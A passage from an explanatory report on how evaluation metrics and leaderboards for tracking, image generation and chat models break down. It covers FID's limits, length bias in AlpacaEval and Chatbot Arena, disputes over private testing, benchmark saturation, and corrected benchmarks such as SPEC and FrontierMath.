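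MOTChallenge also added HOTA scores for old entries, and some appear to be wrong. The table gives FAMNet a HOTA of 0.0, whereas Luiten and colleagues had measured 39.0. The tracker YOONKJ17 has 36.9 instead of 42.9, although its MOTA is the same in both places. Sorting the table by HOTA therefore places both trackers far too low.

### Inception Score and FID

An image generator has no correct answer to match, so its metric has to judge a whole collection of images. The Inception Score, from 2016, does this with Inception-v3, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

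$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the set of class probabilities the network assigns to image $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all the generated images, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are. The score is high when the network assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the images cover many classes. *APEX* (2026) points out that the calculation does not use the real images the generator is supposed to imitate. A generator that repeatedly produced the same clear picture of each class could get a perfect score.

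The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), proposed in 2017, compares generated images with real ones. It passes both sets through the same network, but instead of class labels it uses 2,048 numbers from a late layer, which describe each image's features. It then computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

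FID therefore does not detect differences that leave the means and covariances unchanged. Suppose that some feature is always either −1 or 1, equally often, in real photographs, but follows a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in generated ones. The two distributions are quite different, but the feature adds nothing to the FID. The formula would fully compare the two sets if features were normally distributed, but *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites tests showing that they are not, even for standard datasets. FID also takes many images to estimate, because the covariance matrix has so many entries. *MIND* (2026) gives the usual number as 10,000 or 50,000.

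### Better FID without better images

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) give clear evidence in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that FID can mislead. Researchers normally measure FID on ImageNet against the training images. On this measure, real photographs from the validation set score 1.68 and many recent generators score below 1.5, so by FID the generated images are more realistic than real photographs. But when Yang and colleagues asked people to choose between generated and real images, people chose the real ones more often, even against their best generator, which had an FID of 0.77.

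They also trained generators to lower FID directly. This had seemed impractical, since each training step would have needed tens of thousands of images. Their method keeps running statistics from earlier steps and adjusts the generator using only the latest batch. They did the same with distances measured by newer image networks, such as SigLIP and MAE, and compared the results by a broader score:

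$$\text{FDr}^6 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\text{distance of generated images from training images under network } i}{\text{distance of validation images from training images under network } i}$$

Real validation images score 1 by definition, and lower is better. The table gives results for one small generator.

| Trained to lower the distance under | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| (before this training) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
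| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| (real validation images) | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The second row has the best FID, but Yang and colleagues judged that the versions trained with newer networks drew objects better. With another generator, JiT-B, training on FID alone cut FID from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The comparison is a little unfair because the retrained JiT-B also had to produce each image in one step instead of many.

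None of the versions in the table trained on CLIP, one of the six networks in FDr⁶. Under CLIP, the ratio fell from 23.3 to 21.1 for the version trained on Inception and to 10.8 for the one trained on SigLIP, which counts against the objection that FDr⁶ favours generators trained on the networks it includes. The human study tested generators trained on the combination of three networks, and people preferred them to the originals, but it did not compare them with generators trained on FID alone. The claim that the lowest-FID version looks worse therefore depends on sample pictures and on the new metric. FDr⁶ still assumes normally distributed features, and Yang and colleagues say that it should not replace human evaluation.

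FID also depends on details that have nothing to do with the generator. A program has to resize each image before it enters the Inception network, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* cites work in which different resizing methods shifted FID by several points on identical data. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) adds that results vary between software libraries, and even between versions of one library. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) notes that FID is sensitive to compression artifacts that people can't see. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, two strong generators had FIDs of 1.16 and 1.17. Such a small gap is meaningful only if the same program measured both, so the researchers regenerated 50,000 images from each published model and scored them all in one pipeline. BLEU had the same problem with differences in tokenisation.

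### The alternatives to FID

Researchers have had alternatives to FID since at least 2018. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) keeps the Inception features but does not assume they are normally distributed, and its estimate is unbiased even with few images. Versions of precision and recall measure image quality and variety separately, whereas FID combines them in one score. Other proposals replace the Inception network. The Fréchet Wavelet Distance of 2025 uses no trained network, though *APEX* objects that it still assumes a normal distribution.

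None of these had displaced FID by 2026. In May of that year, *MIND* still called it the de facto standard while proposing another distance. Researchers tend to report the alternatives alongside FID. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), for example, gives FID, KID, precision and recall for generated handwritten digits, even though the Inception network learned from colour photographs. Developers also began to train models directly on the Fréchet distance, as Yang and colleagues had. *AdvFD* (August 2026) describes several such methods and adds another. FID will probably become less informative as these methods spread, because developers who use them can lower the score directly instead of finding tricks by trial and error.

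*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* argues that critics of FID keep replacing one number with another. It keeps the existing distance but splits it into exact contributions from different directions in feature space. Researchers could then see which features a generator gets wrong and still compare the total with earlier FIDs.

### What made replacement quick or slow

These cases differ greatly in who calculates the score. KITTI's organisers hold the hidden labels and score every entry on their own server, so they could change the rule for everyone in a day. Nobody is in charge of FID, and each group generates its own images, runs its own scoring program and reports the result in a paper. A group that replaced FID with another metric would have a score that few others could compare with theirs. The same problem helped to keep BLEU in use.

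Replacing metrics was also easier in tracking and detection because the benchmarks had kept old results. MOTChallenge had been releasing the raw output of published trackers since July 2015, so adding a metric only meant running a new script. Yang and colleagues could score old image generators only if the developers had released them, and then had to generate all the images again.

Reform also went faster where people could agree on it. The flaw in AP was arithmetical, and correcting it did not change what the metric meant. HOTA required a judgement about how much identity labels matter, but its designers had unusually good access to the organisers. Andreas Geiger, who co-created KITTI, co-wrote the HOTA paper, and KITTI's tracking page lists Luiten as the contact for questions. Critics of FID disagree about which network to use and which distance to compute, so a researcher who wants to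 switch has no obvious replacement.

These advantages did not guarantee a switch. MOTChallenge also had stored outputs and announced HOTA only a month after KITTI, but five years later it still sorted its table by MOTA. There are few cases to compare, and KITTI made both of the quick changes, so its organisers' attitude may explain them as much as anything else.

KITTI changed its metrics quickly once someone had proposed a good replacement, but by then MOTA had been the main tracking metric for almost 15 years. Usable alternatives to FID appeared within about a year, and most of the delay in replacing it has come since then.

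## Preference leaderboards: answer length, style and changing judges

A request to a chat assistant, such as "help me write a complaint to my landlord", has many good answers, so organisers can't score responses against an answer key or a reference text. Some of the best-known leaderboards for chat models show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better, which makes the judge's preferences part of the metric. On AlpacaEval the judge is a language model that favoured long answers, so developers could easily raise their scores by making their models' answers longer. On Chatbot Arena the judges are members of the public, who also like long answers and became harder to please over time.

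### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns votes of this kind into a rating for each competitor. It assumes that every chat model has a fixed strength and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The 400 is a convention from chess, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. In December 2023, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1112. With that 105-point gap, the formula gives GPT-4 Turbo a $1/(1+10^{-105/400})$ chance of winning, or about 65%.

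A program finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the observed votes most probable. If A won 75 of 100 votes against B and there were no other votes, the best-fitting gap would be $400\log_{10}(75/25)$, or about 191 points. If B then beat C by the same margin, the formula would predict that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody had compared them. A leaderboard can therefore rank a hundred models without testing every pair. The prediction fails if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

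Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so organisers fix the scale by giving one model a permanent rating. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, that model is Mixtral-8x7B, with a rating of 1114.

### AlpacaEval and the judge that liked long answers

AlpacaEval has a simpler design that compares every model with the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The tested model and the baseline both answer 805 fixed instructions. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

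The designers randomised the order of the two answers in case the judge favoured one position, but they did not adjust for length, because people in their data had a similar preference for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested the effect of length by asking models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible. GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 50% against itself by definition, scored 64.3% when asked for detail and 22.9% when asked to be concise. Asking for detail raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% that an older version of GPT-4 had scored with no such request.

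It is harder to establish whether developers deliberately exploited this. An open model from the company Snorkel, tuned on preference data, had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4, and its answers were nearly twice as long. Models of this type lost the most places when Dubois and colleagues corrected for length. They regard this as consistent with exploitation, but training on preferences might have led to long answers even if the developer never thought about AlpacaEval.

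The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. For each comparison, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ as

$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\big(\tfrac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

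Here $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of 2,000 words counts for little more than one of 1,000. After fitting the equation to the judge's past verdicts, they set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities.

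In an invented example, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient $\phi$ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the uncorrected win rate is $\text{logistic}(-0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or about 55%. Without the length term it is $\text{logistic}(-0.4)$, or about 40%, so the model appeared better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

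The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues also fit most of the equation separately for each model and keep the instruction difficulties fixed, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of existing models.

GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when its instructions about length changed. Across the models tested this way, the spread in scores caused by such instructions fell from about 25% of a model's average score to 10%. GPT-4 rose to 38.1% and the Snorkel model fell to 30.0%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, measured on 38 models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

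The correction also created a loophole. A developer could truncate a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave the good ones intact. The regression would attribute the losses to short length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless the data strongly support a large one. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

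Agreement with Arena is an imperfect test, because Arena's voters also like long answers. Presumably the AI judge liked them even more, since removing the effect of length brought its ranking closer to the voters'. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports a broader problem with AI judges, whose preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model is aligned.

### Chatbot Arena moves from Elo to Bradley–Terry

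On Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023, visitors type any request and receive answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Developers can't memorise the questions, because visitors keep writing new ones.

At first LMSYS used Elo ratings, which chess organisations have used for over 60 years. Elo uses the same formula for win probabilities, but updates the ratings after every game:

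$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

With $K = 20$, a model that had a 65% chance of winning and lost would drop 13 points. Recent games therefore count for more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A language model with fixed weights does not change, so the order of the votes only added noise. LMSYS had been working around this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time.

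In December 2023 LMSYS switched from Elo to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the whole history of votes and ignores their order. The ranking hardly changed. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide under Elo and now reflected how many votes each model had received.

Since Bradley–Terry assumes that a model never changes, LMSYS also began to list dated versions of commercial models separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201, and the June version had 1152. People might have preferred the March version, but it had also left the site before many newer models arrived, and the voters might have changed in the meantime. LMSYS put the March version back online, and it still did well in 1,000 new votes.

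### Controlling for style

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied much the same idea as length-controlled AlpacaEval to human votes. LMSYS added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: length, and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. Each feature enters as a proportional difference, $(a-b)/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two answers' values, and is then rescaled. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The regression estimates how much each feature helps an answer to win, and the models' ratings exclude these estimated effects.

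Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. The table shows some of the changes in rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
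| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader stayed first, but two small models that had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped well below it. Claude 3 Opus gained more when the regression controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length, even though length had a large coefficient. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so a regression that leaves out length probably attributes part of length's effect to formatting.

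The method can't distinguish padding from useful length. A model that works through a hard problem step by step will write more and may also be right more often. The regression would then attribute some of that quality to style. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials to separate the two.

The organisers, who later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena, have continued to adjust the regression. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they returned the leaderboard for models with web search to plain Bradley–Terry in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 they began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Voters there favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if an earlier answer in the chat came from the same company. The organisers added a term to the regression for each bias. Because Arena's metric has changed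 several times, a rating from 2023 is not strictly comparable with one from 2026.

### The dispute over private testing

Adding style terms does not address selective submission. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that between January and March 2025 Meta tested 27 private variants without disclosing them, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Another 16 from Meta appeared on the leaderboard for image understanding. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

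In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered on the public leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the ordinary public version to Arena and promised to update their rules.

To measure what a company gains by choosing among variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

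LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from such noise. The more important disagreement is over the size of that benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

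A rough calculation supports something closer to LMArena's figure. The intervals in the experiment extend about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would be about 20 points too high on average. Votes cast after the release would dilute this surplus, leaving about half of it once they equalled the earlier votes in number. If the variants differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but part of it is then a real improvement. LMArena also argues this, saying that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Even so, 20 points would matter near the top of a crowded leaderboard, and a company that can test only one variant doesn't get this advantage.

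The two sides also disagree about data. Companies see the requests that visitors send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received under 30%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters.

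LMArena denies that it had a secret policy or gave anyone preferential treatment. It says that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private variants if there was capacity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants each company could have at a time, for example to three.

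The rules in force in 2026 only partly meet these demands. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April, developers may still test several variants anonymously and receive the results in private. If a company then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that lists a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the listed one. Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may be partly luck, but they still can't find out how many variants a company tried.

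### When the judges change

The organisers can change the regression or the rules, but they have less control over who votes, what people ask and how strictly voters judge. Changes to the site also cause some drift. A new interface launched in May 2025 lets visitors continue a conversation after voting, and passes the winning answer on to the next two models. LMArena found that including votes cast later in a conversation lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

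Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the voters themselves had changed. They used Arena's public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only the votes between models that could not have changed, either because the developer had published the weights or because the name referred to a fixed, dated version. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They then estimated

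$$P(\text{both are bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{months since May 2023}$$

where $\alpha_p$ is a separate constant for each pair $p$. The constants absorb how good the two models are, so $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same pair changed.

The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all votes, including those on new models, the share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

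The ranking was much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the votes that chose one of the two answers, and this share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The share fell during 2023, but there were few votes then, on a small set of early models.

However, ratings can change even when preferences don't. In calculating ratings, Chen, Zheng and Zhu count a "both are bad" vote, like a tie, as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, its average score is about 0.62, which corresponds to a rating gap of 83 points. If only 56% are decisive, its score is 0.59 and the gap shrinks to 66 points, though the models stay in the same order.

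### Ruling out the prompts, the models and the interface

"Both are bad" votes could also have increased because people asked harder questions, companies ran the same models with different settings, or the site's design changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested each explanation by repeating the estimate, either with controls for it or on votes it should not affect.

| Votes and controls | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
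|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Controls for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between 11 major interface changes | 2.61 |
| Within periods between all 56 interface changes | 1.03 |

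One language model labelled the difficulty of every prompt by the same criteria, so "complex" meant the same thing in 2023 as in 2024. Answer length served as a check on hidden settings, since a new system prompt or output limit would often make a model write more or less. To track changes to the interface, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the public history of the site's code. The share of "both are bad" votes moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at major changes, but it moved by the same amount at 36 comparison dates without a major change. Only two of the shifts at major changes were statistically significant, and both were decreases.

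The log does not include the text of any prompt or answer, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu could not compare verdicts on an identical question at different times. Their closest comparison used votes on prompts that recurred often, where the rise was 1.61 points a month but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

The log suggests that individual voters became stricter, so the change was not only a matter of stricter people replacing more lenient ones. Among the 24,508 voters whose recorded votes span at least a month, the same voter became stricter by 1.90 points a month. In the much smaller set of cases where a voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month, perhaps because they had become used to better models elsewhere. However, the log identifies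 voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people, and an apparently new voter may have voted before from another address.

The data can't establish that rising expectations made voters stricter, though that is the natural explanation. The average quality of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line over these months, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew steadily, such as public familiarity with AI. Voters may also have been reading more carefully and noticing more mistakes, without expecting more. Since people who compare chatbots on Arena are unusually interested in AI, the general public may have changed more slowly or not at all. The log ends in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether voters have become stricter since.

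### Using unchanged models to correct the drift

If all voters become stricter together, verdicts on every unchanged model should shift equally, so some of these models can serve as a reference for the others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months.

1. They set aside every vote that involved the model.
2. From the remaining votes on unchanged pairs, they estimated how much stricter voters were in each month.
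3. They subtracted these monthly amounts from the verdicts on the model they had set aside.
4. They measured what trend remained.

For example, suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rises from 15% to 22% over five months, or 1.4 points a month. If the share on the other pairs rises by six points over the same period, the model's increase is only one point larger, or 0.2 points a month.

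The actual results were close to this. Before the correction, the average trend was 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Each model's correction excluded its own votes, so the method did not simply remove whatever trend it found.

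This works only while the old models stay on the site. Arena's rules allow the organisers to retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by 2025. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend keeping a set of unchanged models in use. A stricter version would also fix the prompts, by showing voters the same saved questions and answers each month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu would still publish the uncorrected figure beside the corrected one, because people's needs may really have grown, and a company deciding whether its model is good enough has to satisfy its current users.

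## Saturated benchmarks and the break in the record when they are replaced

A score on a test with an answer key cannot exceed 100%, whereas a Chatbot Arena rating has no upper limit. When the best systems approach 100%, most questions no longer distinguish between them, and many of the questions they still miss may be faulty. Organisers then have to repair, replace or abandon the test, and each option interrupts the record of past scores.

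### When a lead is only noise

Suppose two systems take a test of 200 questions, and one gets 190 right and the other 188. The standard error of the leader's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 points, so its one-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in its own score. The gap between two scores is noisier still. If the systems make mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap is about 2.3 points, and the test would need around 4,000 questions before a one-point lead became statistically significant.

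Real systems tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gap between their scores less noisy, but a two-question lead could still easily be due to chance. In the case most favourable to the leader, the two systems agree on 198 questions and the leader wins the other two. If the systems were equally good, one of them would win both of those questions half the time.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index of saturation on this idea. They take the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, and compare the gap with its noise:

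$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index is near 1 when the top five are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. An ordinary standard error would divide by the number of questions $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ because a few benchmarks in their sample have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise hardly ever look saturated. A test of 200 questions therefore counts as if it had about 14. These invented scores show how much this choice changes the index.

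| Best score | Fifth-best score | Index with $\sqrt{n}$ | Index with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when it is 0.7 or more. The benchmark in the second row is saturated by that standard, although the five-point gap would be almost significant in an ordinary significance test.

### What delays saturation

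Of the 60 text-only benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 scored at least 0.7 on the index. That count depends heavily on the formula. When they divided by $n$ instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. The index also has no term for how high the scores are. It would be just as high if the five best models all scored around 30%, even though a better kind of model might easily spread the scores out again. The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

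Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was above 0.7 for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. In a regression that included all the recorded properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent association with saturation. The association with the number of questions, $n$, is partly built into the index, because a larger $n$ lowers it even when the scores stay the same. Writing more questions is still good advice if the aim is to tell similar systems apart.

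Several supposed protections against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-text answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed more durable than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. Expert-written benchmarks, however, were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the question.

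They add that saturation can be good news, because if a test is valid and models have mastered the task, there is nothing to fix. But high scores bunch together in much the same way when the questions models still miss have wrong answers in the answer key.

### Two older ways of renewing a test

Computer makers had already run into a similar problem. In 1988 four of them founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to measure processors by how fast they ran real programs. The first suite, described in Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, was released in October 1989 and had ten programs. A machine's result on each program was its speed relative to an old reference machine, and its overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios.

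One program, matrix300, spent its time in a small loop of matrix operations. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, began to reorder that loop so that the data stayed in fast memory, which could make matrix300 run five times faster or more. In a geometric mean of ten ratios, a fivefold gain on one program multiplies the overall score by $5^{1/10}$, an increase of about 17%, even if the other nine run no faster. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* describes tests of an IBM workstation that used special compiler settings only for matrix300 and one other program.

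The technique was a real advance, and it helped other programs that worked on large matrices. In the newsgroup thread *Re: gcc as benchmark?* (1995), the computer architect John Mashey counted matrix300 among the benchmarks that natural improvements in compilers had undermined. He added that compiler writers made "frenzied efforts to crack" benchmarks, so even carefully built ones degraded over time.

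In January 1992 SPEC replaced the whole suite with two new ones, of six and 14 programs. It dropped matrix300, kept six of the old programs and swapped others for longer-running versions. Dixit's second reason for the change is that machines had become so fast that they finished some programs too quickly for accurate timing, a problem that resembles saturation. SPEC's members also voted against combining the two new results into one number, although the old combined score had been popular.

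Compiler writers soon also found a way to exploit eqntott, a program kept from the 1989 suite. SPEC noted that one optimisation helped eqntott more than it helped most other software, and compared this with matrix300. SPEC's rules forbid software designed specifically for its benchmarks. Under these rules, SPEC threw out 2600 results for Intel CPUs because Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at two programs in the 2017 suite, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*.

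SPEC has kept replacing its suites, most recently in May 2026. For the first three months it still accepted results on the 2017 suite alone. For the next three it required each 2017 result to be accompanied by a 2026 result, and it set 3 November as the old suite's closing date. Anyone who publishes a new 2017 result elsewhere must disclose that the suite is retired. SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones, because the suites differ in code, data and the hardware they stress. It expects machines that did well on the old suite to do well on the new one, but with many exceptions. When ServeTheHome ran the new suite on desktop chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, their relative positions hardly changed.

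CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, renews its test differently. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have gathered proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Contestants submit their predictions before they can see the answers. The targets are new each time, while the main score has stayed much the same for over two decades:

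$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the largest percentage of the protein's building blocks that the scorer can bring within $d$ ångströms of their true positions by laying the prediction over the real structure. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If 30% are within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and 90% within eight, the prediction scores 65.

The score is calculated from physical distances, so 65 means roughly the same degree of accuracy for any protein, whereas the meaning of 65% on a set of exam questions depends on how hard the questions were. CASP's targets also vary in difficulty, so its organisers group them by how closely they resemble known structures. In the hardest group, the best median score rose from just under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, and no plausible difference in difficulty could explain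 a rise that large.

SPEC's method gives exact comparisons until a suite is replaced, which took nine years for the 2017 suite, and then the record starts again, while CASP's method gives approximate comparisons over a much longer period. Even with fresh targets, CASP became saturated for single proteins. The best scores left little room for improvement after 2020, and later rounds focused more on other problems, such as how several molecules fit together.

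### FrontierMath: the same problems with corrected answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each problem has an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI publishes twelve of the problems and keeps the rest private. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems in the first.

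Epoch AI lists the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five. In Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally difficult problems, it corrected twelve and removed seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, and 338 remain.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Scores rose for all models, while the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4.

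Both effects are to be expected if many of the errors were wrong answers in the key. A model that solves such a problem correctly gets no credit, and a model that fails usually gets none either, because it rarely makes the same mistake as the key. Suppose the key is wrong for a fifth of the problems. A model that can solve 80% of all the problems then scores 64%, and one that can solve half scores 40%. Correcting the key raises the scores to 80% and 50%, which widens the gap from 24 points to 30 but doesn't change the order.

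The extent of the errors in FrontierMath surprised even its makers. When Epoch AI published an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. It allowed for 10% to be conservative and concluded that about a fifth of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of those problems may have seemed out of reach only because their recorded answers were wrong.

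Epoch AI kept the first version's results on separate pages marked "old". Comparing one of those scores with Claude Fable 5's 87% would overstate how much models had improved, because part of the difference comes from the corrections. The break is smaller than SPEC's, since 203 of the 338 remaining problems needed no change.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

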